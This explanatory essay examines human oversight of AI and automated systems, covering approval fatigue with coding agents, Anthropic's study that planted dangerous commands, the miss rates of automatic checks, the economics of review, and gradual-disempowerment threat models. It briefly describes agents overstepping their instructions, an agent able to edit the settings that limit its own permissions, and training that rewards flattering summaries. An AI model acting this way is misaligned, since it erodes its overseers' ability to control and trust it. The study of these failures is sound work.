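That would be a serious loss of skill after only three months, but the study doesn't firmly establish the cause. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The detection rate *with* the software was also below the original rate, at 25.3 per cent, which is hard to explain by lost skill alone. A randomised trial that followed the same doctors for longer would be much more convincing. For now, the study is a reason to measure unaided performance wherever people are expected to take over from a machine.

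### The pair against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that, on average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone. Their meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, which provided 370 measurements of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The effect size was −0.23 standard deviations, so if scores in an experiment had a standard deviation of ten points, the pair would score about 2.3 points below the better of the two alone. This contradicts the assumption, which owners often make, that a person and a machine together must do better than either alone.

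The pairs did beat people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, so an AI system usually helps a person. Adding a person to an AI system may or may not help. The pairs outperformed people by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI alone, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Working with people raised the AI's accuracy in one of the experiments and lowered it in another. In the first, people classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. In the second, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, but together they reached 69. People who are good at a task probably also know when to ignore the machine. Those judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

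This is a problem for supervision of very capable machines, because every improvement in the machine moves more tasks into the second group. But the meta-analysis measured average performance, and owners often keep a supervisor to prevent rare disasters. As with the students' flight scores, an average can hide what happens on the few occasions when the machine is badly wrong. The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023, before current AI systems. A 2026 test of people who supervise coding agents points to the same conclusion, though it is not a replication.

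### Approving what an agent asks to do

An AI agent that writes software may ask its user for permission dozens of times in a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to this user and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their reasoning has several steps:

- The user has her own task to finish, while also judging each of the agent's actions and foreseeing its consequences.
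- The agent produces plans, explanations and commands faster than she can read them.
- Most requests are harmless, so she gets used to approving them quickly. This is *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention of a person who must approve many requests, most of them harmless.
- Because the agent does the work, she loses touch with the code and gets less practice at writing it.
- She is then less able to judge the next request, and more tempted to approve it unread.

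The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the later ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their evidence for lasting damage to a supervisor's abilities comes more from research outside agent supervision, including a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The lower connectivity might only mean that they were doing less of the work at the time.

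Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise an action in a plan that is still unfolding, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The reply shows that adapting will be harder, but some people do seem to be trying. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. These users may be moving from in the loop to on the loop and using their attention better, or they may just be giving the agent longer tasks, with more to interrupt.

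Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93 per cent of the tool's permission requests. By August the share was 97 per cent, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts switched off, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate alone is little evidence of how carefully people review requests. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 per cent of them. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, someone has to insert a dangerous request deliberately.

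Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the command replaced the text of one permission request, although approving it would not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

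The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why testers missed 83 per cent of the dangerous commands when they were still fresh. Many presumably never read the request, or read it without seeing the danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

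That second paper also examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that did not make the effect clear. The reports probably overrepresent spectacular failures, so they are more useful for understanding how review fails than for estimating how often it does.

Anthropic's study has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. The company was also making the case for an automatic check that would replace most of the approval requests. Still, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found similar habits among software practitioners, who described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. They also described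 agents that did more than asked without crossing any permission boundary. Even a perfectly attentive approver might miss this, because each action could be acceptable on its own.

### How advice becomes authority

A supervisor can lose control over decisions even when the system only gives advice. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that people who formally make the decisions may lack the time, knowledge or confidence to check the system's recommendations. An officer with seconds to approve a target is an extreme case, but the problem also arises in professions where people work slowly and carefully.

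In 1992, Friedman and Kahn warned that as doctors came to trust a program such as APACHE, which advised on critically ill patients, acting on its recommendations could become standard practice, and the recommendations would become harder to challenge. The program might then in effect determine decisions that doctors still signed.

Fear of blame can lead a doctor to defer to the program even when she thinks it is probably mistaken. If she follows it and is wrong, she can explain that she followed normal practice, but if she overrules it and is wrong, she has to defend her own judgement. This weakens Karnofsky's case for tools that only display their answers, because the program makes most of the decisions even though the doctor remains in the loop for every one.

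This can happen even if the program has no drive for power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make the more general point that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. But relying on advice is not the same as giving up authority for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people who delegate decisions may keep the right to take them back and the means to replace the system. A hospital could check whether its doctors still have this authority by counting how often they overrule the program and looking at what happens to those who do.

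Training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if tired users approve whatever is easy to read, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even less likely. The result would resemble Drexler's adviser that gains by raising its client's chance of saying yes. This feedback loop remains a hypothesis, but it is plausible, since the paper also cites evidence that users already prefer models that flatter them.

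### Fewer approvals, in better places

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for fewer approvals. Anthropic reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut approval requests by 84 per cent. This saves a lot of clicking, but it may not make the user much more alert. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the sandbox removes 840 of the harmless ones, the user still sees only one dangerous request in every 160.

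Choosing which actions need approval may matter more than reducing the number of approvals. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. Software then blocks the worst, allows the harmless ones and sends the rest to a person. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar working system for scientific computing. Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's project freely, but must ask before changing files elsewhere or submitting a job. The designers added the rule about other files because an agent could otherwise edit the settings that limit its own permissions.

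People also seem to review some things more willingly than others. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3 per cent of its requests to take individual actions. The gap shows that users read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, because they may reject a plan when they dislike its style or have changed their minds. A plan also describes the work at a level where the user knows things the agent doesn't, such as which database her colleagues are using. However, the agent may not follow the plan.

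Anthropic offers an automatic check, called auto mode, that reviews actions in the user's place. In the test with planted commands, it blocked 89 per cent of those that the testers saw. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that such a check is safer than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through.

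Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who does roughly this. He lets Claude Code work unattended on his own code but looks at each action when it reviews other teams' work. That seems sensible, because he can undo mistakes in his own code more easily than mistakes that affect his colleagues.

### Planted errors, rotation and practice

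People miss rare events partly because they seldom see them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target object, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Planting extra targets should keep people more alert, and it also shows the employer who has stopped looking. Airports already do this by projecting false images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

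Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors in the work of AI agents, and giving anyone who misses one a break, a change of task or retraining. An employer would need to plant quite a few, because a reviewer who catches only half of them will still catch three in a row one time in eight. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff instead of helping them.

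Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Her objection is weaker if supervisors know that their employer plants errors and learn right afterwards which ones were planted. They can then distrust an individual request without concluding that the whole system is unreliable.

Rotation deals with fatigue more directly, and the falling catch rate in Anthropic's study is a reason to try it. But each person taking over needs time to learn the state of the process. If that takes a quarter of an hour and a person can watch well for half an hour, each half-hour of good watching takes at least 45 minutes of somebody's time. Rotation adds less time where each decision stands alone, as in checking luggage, than where the supervisor has to follow a long plan.

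To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. Some operators may welcome this. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that regular unaided work would be prudent for doctors too, although nobody has yet shown how much they would need. People need the most practice with machines that rarely fail, even though it seems least necessary there, because those machines give them the least experience of taking over.

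### Second checks

Adding a second person may not catch more of the computer's errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested two-person crews and found them just as likely as people working alone to miss events the computer had failed to announce, and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss unannounced events, probably because the training prompts them to question what the computer tells them, and in those cases it tells them nothing.

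Telling people that they are responsible doesn't reliably help either, although employers and laws on human oversight often depend on it. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In a hiring study that BrainFacts describes, it didn't help to remind people that the final decision was theirs, but it did help to give them several ratings of a candidate instead of one overall score.

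A second check is most useful when it is independent, so that whatever misled the first checker doesn't also mislead the second. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having a reviewer record her own decision before she sees the machine's. Anthropic similarly hides the agent's explanations from the automatic check, so that they cannot lead the check to approve a bad action.

If two of Anthropic's testers had reviewed each planted command, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would have caught it about 25 per cent of the time, against 13.6 per cent for one tester, so two inattentive people would still be a weak safeguard. The testers were also a poor backup for the automatic check, stopping only six of the 116 planted commands it let through, or about 5 per cent. That is well below their average, so the commands the software missed were probably also the hardest for people to recognise.

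## Whether commercial incentives keep a person in the loop

A reviewer who misses many of a machine's errors can still earn her wages if the errors she catches would have been expensive. A firm that cares only about profit will keep her when:

*error rate × loss borne by the firm × share of errors caught > cost of review + cost of delay*

Suppose a builder uses software to pay its suppliers. One payment in 100 contains an error, and each error costs $1,000. A clerk paid $40 an hour spends five minutes checking each payment and catches 60 per cent of the errors. Ignoring delay, her check saves the builder 0.01 × $1,000 × 0.6 = $6 per payment and costs $3.33, so the builder keeps it. Then a new version of the software halves the error rate. The check now saves only $3 per payment, so the builder drops it. The check saves more than it costs only if the error rate is above about 0.56 per cent.

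Although the software has improved, more errors get through without the clerk. The share of payments that go out wrong rises from 0.4 per cent with the old software and the clerk to 0.5 per cent with the new software alone. The builder still saves money, because the extra errors cost $1 per payment and the clerk cost $3.33.

The builder's choice looks worse if other people bear some of the loss. If half of each $1,000 loss falls on the suppliers, the builder counts only $500, and the check is worth only $3 to it even at the original error rate. It will therefore drop a check that costs $3.33 and would have saved $6 in total. Liability rules can shift these losses back onto the builder.

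| Case | Error rate | Loss borne by the firm | Share caught | Value of the check | Worth $3.33? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 1% | $1,000 | 60% | $6 | Yes |
| Better software | 0.5% | $1,000 | 60% | $3 | No |
| Half the loss falls on suppliers | 1% | $500 | 60% | $3 | No |
| Clerk catches half as many errors | 1% | $1,000 | 30% | $3 | No |
| Better software, larger payments | 0.5% | $10,000 | 60% | $30 | Yes |

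Better software can make review less valuable because it leaves fewer errors to catch, and people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A reviewer may even make results worse by overruling correct decisions, as the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests for machines that outperform people. Delay can add to the cost of review. If holding each payment for a check cost the builder $3 in lost discounts, the check would cost $6.33 in total, more than it would save even with the original software.

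But owners tend to give better software bigger jobs, and the larger possible losses can make review worthwhile again. A firm can also review selectively. Suppose the improved software can pick out a tenth of the payments that contains 80 per cent of the errors. The error rate is 4 per cent in that tenth, so a check is worth $24. In the rest it is about 0.1 per cent, and a check is worth 67 cents. The builder should have the clerk check only that tenth. The formula therefore predicts that people will stop reviewing most decisions but keep reviewing a few, provided that the software can identify those few.

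The builder also needs to know the software's error rate, which it learns mostly by checking payments. If it stops checking altogether, it may not notice when an update makes the software worse. Checking one payment in 50 at random would cost less than seven cents per payment and keep the figures current. But it would do little about very rare disasters, because an error that happens once in a million payments will probably not appear in the first 100,000. If such an error would bankrupt a firm, the firm also has no reason to count any loss beyond what it owns.

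### Gwern's case for agents

The formula treats the software's quality as given. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system that acts on its own will beat one that only advises, both at getting things done and at learning.

The argument about getting things done relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When engineers speed up one step of a process, the other steps take up a larger share of the total time, so further improvements to that step achieve less. If a person takes up half the time needed to make a trading decision, speeding up the program can't make the whole process more than twice as fast.

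Suppose software takes nine minutes to do a task and a person takes one minute to approve the result. Removing her would save a tenth of the total time. If the software becomes ten times faster, it takes 54 seconds and she still takes a minute, so removing her would save more than half. The owner then has more reason to remove her, even though she is no slower than before.

Gwern's chess example shows that a person can lose her place in the loop because she makes the results worse, not only because she is slow. In "advanced chess", a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the human mainly picked between moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, Gwern writes, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. The human's remaining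 job was largely to prepare openings before the game.

The less familiar argument is that a program needs less data to learn when it can choose what to examine next than when it has to use whatever it gets. Suppose an excavator's software has to find where clay gives way to gravel along a 100-metre line. Locating the change to within a metre with evenly spaced test holes takes 99 holes, one every metre. A program that chooses each hole after seeing the result of the last can test the middle of the remaining stretch each time and finish in seven.

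Gwern finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results, including in positions that no human game had reached. A system trained only on records of human work may also have large gaps, because competent people avoid the worst mistakes and leave no record of what happens after them. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

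These are good reasons to expect developers to *train* systems by letting them act, but they don't show that owners will let the finished systems act without approval. AlphaGo could have played millions of practice games and then advised a human player. The reasons apply to use as well as training only when a system has to learn from real consequences, such as how customers respond to its prices. Gwern also accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will remain.

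The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares language models to forklifts in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so strength can belong to the combination of person and machine. He argues that a language model can likewise supply intelligence to its user without having goals of its own. That user could be a person, or could equally be an AI agent that developers have built on top of the model.

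Barak replied to Gwern's essay that the question was more about specialisation than about competition between tools and agents. A model learns most from predicting enormous amounts of existing text, because it can take trillions of training steps without waiting for the result of an action. Developers can then turn the model into a chatbot or an agent with a little further training. He estimated that text prediction took 99.9 per cent of the computing used to build a model like GPT-3.5. Developers have since used far more computing for training by trial and error, so the further training is no longer so small a share.

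Barak's picture usefully corrects the idea that intelligence and independence must grow together, but it offers little assurance that a person will keep directing the system. If the expensive part of the system works equally well for a human user and an automated one, replacing the human is cheap. Barak expects people to build agents and does not argue that a person must always be in the loop. He concludes instead that many competing agents could share the same source of intelligence, which makes a single dominant agent less likely.

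### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Gwern argues that agents will outperform tools but doesn't estimate by how much. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, estimates the difference for a whole economy. It compares two scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps human researchers but never works alone. In "Agent World", AI agents do jobs and research by themselves.

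The two worlds use almost the same equation for economic output, *Y*:

- Tool World: *Y = Kᵅ × (A × H)¹⁻ᵅ*
- Agent World: *Y = Kᵅ × (A × (H + ωN))¹⁻ᵅ*

Here *K* is the stock of buildings and machines, *A* the level of technology, *H* the number of human workers and *N* the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of *ω* people, and Sytsma varies *ω* from one to ten. The exponent *α*, set at 0.35, measures how much output depends on capital. Only population growth can increase the labour force in Tool World, while in Agent World investment in computers increases it too. Agents also speed up the growth of *A* because they can work as researchers.

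Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions about the uncertain quantities, such as how many agents a given amount of computing can run.

| World | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean size in 2045, relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median gap of 2.6 points. Tool World grew slightly faster in about 2 per cent of runs, because the agents in those runs were inefficient and short of computing power.

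Sytsma's summaries variously describe Agent World in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World. The results table supports 3.55 times, and 3.68 times when the comparison is with an economy without AI. A few runs with explosive growth raise the 3.55 average. The median growth rates, compounded over 20 years, make Agent World only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World.

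The result depends heavily on how Sytsma defines the two worlds. Agent World assumes that the agents are safe and replace workers without unrest or political backlash. Tool World ties the supply of labour to human population growth, so it is expected to fall behind. Sytsma is open about all this and presents the worlds as extremes, not forecasts.

The model also doesn't compare supervised agents with unsupervised ones. If one person could supervise 100 agents, a billion agents would need ten million supervisors, which a country the size of the United States could supply. Much of Agent World's growth might therefore still be possible with people on the loop, but not if a person had to approve every action.

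Sytsma calculates that Tool World would need safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025 to make up for its slower growth up to 2045. That cost is fairly low if agents carry a real risk of catastrophe. But everyone benefits from avoiding a catastrophe, while a firm that deploys agents keeps the profits. Firms could therefore have good reason to deploy agents even if society as a whole had good reason to choose Tool World.

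### Limits and kill switches in automated trading

Trading firms took people out of the loop for individual orders long ago. Staff remain on the loop for the day's trading. They set limits in advance on how much a program may buy, how far its prices may stray from the market and how much it may lose, and they keep a kill switch that halts it.

Such limits failed on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, then one of the largest share traders in the United States. Before trading began, its staff had copied new code to seven of eight servers but missed the last, which still held an obsolete program. When the market opened, orders meant for the new code triggered the old program. In about 45 minutes, it sent more than four million orders to the market while handling 212 from customers. Knight lost over $460 million and needed a rescue from investors within days.

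The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails referring to the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software enforced it.

Gwern calls the disaster not too surprising, because a high-frequency trading firm cannot keep many people in its loops and stay profitable. Approving four million orders at one a second would take more than six weeks. A software-enforced limit would have needed no approvals. Even a person with a kill switch could have saved about $400 million by using it within five minutes, assuming the losses built up evenly.

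Knight bore almost all of the losses, so it had a strong commercial reason to install better limits beforehand, but it may have underestimated the risk of something that had never happened. Incentives work better once a firm has seen a disaster, and they are weaker when the damage spreads to others. In the flash crash of 2010, programs that stayed within their own firms' limits could still contribute to a fall in the whole market.

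### Remote staff for robotaxis

A robotaxi company saves a driver's wages on every trip, but it can't let its cars get stuck, so it relies on *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere helps a machine on request without driving it continuously. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's commercial robotaxi fleet more than doubled during 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles.

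Waymo (2026), the largest American operator, reported that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. The fleet was providing over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about a minute and three-quarters per ride. At $40 an hour, that would cost roughly $1.20 per ride, while a driver on the same wage would cost $20 for a half-hour trip.

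Waymo has therefore already made most of the possible saving. Removing the last assistants would save little more, as with the last supervisor of a fleet of excavators, and would leave nobody to help when a car cannot handle a situation. The carmakers' critics and supporters mostly agree that this job will last. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, expects people to have a role in the vehicles' behaviour "for the foreseeable future", according to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*.

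Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars can reject remote assistants' suggestions, and the company says it has never used remote driving to move a car on American roads. A typical exchange lasts a few seconds, and the car usually solves the problem before the assistant answers, according to *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* in the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se. The assistants answer questions such as whether the car may pass an emergency vehicle, but they do not watch for pedestrians the software has missed.

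Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* reports that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car directly at up to ten miles per hour when everything else has failed. It also cites a January report that staff in Austin were using other cars to follow the company's supposedly unmonitored robotaxis. This takes at least one person per robotaxi, so it makes commercial sense only as a temporary stage of testing.

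A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed the risk of keeping a small remote staff. Waymo cars sent so many requests for help at once that the remote team was overwhelmed, and groups of cars sat motionless at intersections, as Thubron describes in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. The same kind of queue forms when heavy rain stops a whole fleet of excavators. Waymo could employ more people for such days, but they would have little to do on other days. Waymo also bears only part of the harm a stationary car causes. The people stuck behind the car bear the rest, so the company has less reason to prepare than the city would like.

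The number of assistants is a poor guide to how often the cars need them. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need help (Senator Markey's office, 2026). All seven declined to give the figures, etn.se reports, and Tesla called them trade secrets. Mary Cummings suspects that companies keep the rates quiet because they would show how far the cars are from real autonomy. Her explanation is plausible, but so is Tesla's, since a rival would learn a lot from the figures. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a ratio of one assistant to 43 cars means that the cars rarely need help or that the staff are overworked.

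Governments can also require more remote operators per vehicle than commercial incentives would. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs, according to the website Human Progress. They have since relaxed the rule. At $40 an hour, one operator for three cars costs $13.33 per car per hour, against 93 cents at Waymo's ratio, so companies had a strong reason to want the rule relaxed.

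### Who reads the code

Software companies can undo many of their mistakes cheaply, so under the formula they have less reason to review each step an agent takes. That fits the habit of switching off Claude Code's permission prompts. Some users have gone further and stopped reading the code it writes. In *45 Thoughts About Agents*, a programmer describes being productive with Claude Code without editing or even looking at the code, and doubts that this was possible before Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

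Human review becomes the bottleneck as agents improve. Suppose an agent attempts a job that would take a programmer eight hours, and she needs 1.6 hours to review each attempt. If half the attempts succeed, she spends 3.2 hours reviewing for each finished job. If only one in five succeeds, she spends eight hours and saves no time. Even if every attempt succeeds, she can review only five jobs in an eight-hour day, however many agents her employer runs. To finish a sixth, she has to review less carefully or skip some reviews.

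An employer can raise that ceiling without giving up review by using automatic tests to reject bad attempts before the reviewer sees them. Programmers have used such tests for decades, which partly explains why agents took hold in software so quickly. But tests find only the faults somebody thought to test for. A security hole may stay hidden for months and then harm the company's customers more than the company. Because the harm comes late and falls partly on outsiders, careful review looks less valuable to the company than it is.

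Companies have kept people involved where a single action is costly or hard to reverse. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carried out tasks on websites, could at launch book a restaurant but handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. In the same article, executives from several software companies promise that people will remain in charge, though Axios warns that this could prove temporary. The promises are weak evidence either way, but a payment checkpoint is better evidence because the company accepts some inconvenience to its customers in return for fewer expensive mistakes.

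### When every firm makes the same choice

The builder, the trading firm and the robotaxi company can each make sensible decisions about their own machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that such decisions could together take control of the economy, the state and culture away from people, even if no machine ever disobeyed its owner.

They argue that these institutions serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and complain, and partly because the institutions depend on human work. An employer who treats workers badly enough loses them, and a government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. AI that does the work weakens this dependence. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies, for example, has less reason to care what its citizens want. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't,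 and the successful firms can use their wealth to influence the rules. Voting and consumer choice then have less influence as well.

Firms can each gain by dropping human review, yet all end up worse off if every firm does so. Suppose 1,000 firms each run a human review that costs $3,000 a year more than it saves them. Each review also prevents $10,000 of harm that would otherwise be spread evenly over all 1,000 firms, at $10 each. A firm that drops its review saves $3,000 and suffers $10 of harm, so it gains $2,990. If every firm does the same, each saves $3,000 but suffers $10,000 of harm, leaving it $7,000 worse off. No firm can fix this alone, because restoring its own review would cost it $3,000 and spare it only $10 of harm.

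The example assumes that the wider harm exists and that nobody can make the firms cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect both, but their claim about a permanent, worldwide loss of control goes well beyond the evidence from trading firms and robotaxis. In those cases, people gave up routine decisions but kept limits, checkpoints and the ability to switch the machines off. The cases do not show that people could no longer act together to use these controls.

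Faithful service to owners isn't enough to stop the drift, even if machines would warn their owners about it and help them look for ways to resist it. A loyal adviser to one of the 1,000 firms would correctly tell it to drop the review. The advisers would have to negotiate an agreement that bound all the firms. Better advice might make such agreements easier to reach, or it might just make each firm better at evading them.

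In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a stronger objection, that the argument leaves out people's reactions. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback makes the loss of control worse. Jedlička points out that people also organise, strike, regulate and refuse, and that they respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect to lose control to AI may act years before they would have lost it. A society that became powerless without a serious fight would be unusual.

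There are already small examples of this resistance. California has kept a person at the controls of tractors despite years of pressure from farmers and manufacturers, and protests made San Francisco withdraw its policy allowing deadly robots within days. Jedlička does not claim such reactions will always restrain the machines. People may also become attached to AI systems, or find earlier choices hard to reverse.

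The objection is strongest for the early stages, while employers and governments still need most people's work. A strike by remote assistants could stop a robotaxi fleet today, because the cars cannot operate without them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a later stage, when a strike would stop very little. Whether people would react in time depends on how visible the change is before then, and they would hardly notice a firm dropping one human review from one payment system.

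## How law and liability change the choice

A law can keep the builder's clerk checking payments either by requiring a person to take part or by making the builder pay for the errors that get through when nobody does. The builder dropped the clerk's check, which cost $3.33, because half of each loss fell on the suppliers and the check was worth only $3 to the builder. If the suppliers can recover their losses from the builder in court, the check is worth the full $6 again, and the builder keeps the clerk even if no law requires one.

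Once better software halves the error rate, liability no longer gives a builder reason to employ the person who checks payments, because her check costs more than the losses it prevents, even if the builder bears all of them. A rule requiring a human check would keep her in the job but wouldn't ensure that she catches errors. A builder that employs her only to comply will want her to spend five seconds on each payment instead of five minutes. Older rules, such as California's for tractors and the American one for drone pilots, mostly specify where the person must be. Newer rules for AI are also meant to specify what the person must be able to do.

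### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

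- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, which lists what overseers must be able to do, does not require them to approve each decision before it takes effect. A bank could let software reject loan applications while an employee watches and reverses the rejections she thinks are wrong. Makers must build in the means of oversight or tell the buyer what to arrange. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

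The list is sensible, but it describes abilities rather than results. The students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight experiment knew the computer could be wrong, but usually followed its wrong instructions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the bank's employee has an override button, while an experiment could slip bad rejections into her queue and count how many she reverses.

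Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that match faces in a station against a watchlist. It puts people in the loop, because nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm one in 25. The real rate is probably higher, because both are comparing the same two faces, which the software picked for looking alike.

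Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. EU or national law can also waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider that check disproportionate. This exception could remove a safeguard against mistaken matches that can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

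No company has to comply with Article 14 yet, because an amending law postponed its deadlines. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, standalone systems such as hiring software now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Systems inside regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

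### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan can have such an effect. Organisations may still automate these decisions where a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Organisations that rely on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

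Companies may be able to use the word "solely" to avoid Article 22 by having an employee take part in the decision, however little she does. Wilson and colleagues think the vast majority of AI systems probably fall outside the rule for this reason. Adding a reviewer to protect people could therefore remove one of their legal protections.

Regulators and courts have partly closed this gap. European data-protection authorities advised in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. In a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic.

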